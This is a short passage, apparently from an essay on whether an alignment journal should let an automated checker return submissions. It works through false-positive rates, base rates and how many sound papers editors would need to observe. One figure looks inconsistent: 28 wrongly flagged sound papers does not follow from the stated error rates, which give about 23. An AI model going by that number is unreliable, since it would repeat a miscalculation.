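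The results would get worse if authors ran a tool such as Deep Review before submitting, as many alignment researchers probably will. If only 15 of the 300 papers still had a serious flaw, a check with the same error rates would return about 10 flawed papers and 28 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of the returns would be mistaken. The check would probably also detect less than 70 percent of the remaining flaws.

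For nine in ten returns to be right in the original example, the check could wrongly flag only about 2 percent of sound papers. If it checked ten claims per paper and its mistakes were independent, it could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 500.

With 300 submissions a year, the journal doesn't need to return papers automatically. An editor could check each of the 66 flagged papers in 20 minutes, or 22 hours a year in total, and avoid returning most of the 24 sound ones. The editors would also learn how often the flags are right, which they need to know before they automate anything. To be 95 percent confident that the check wrongly flags fewer than 2 percent of sound papers, they would have to see it pass about 150 sound papers in a row.
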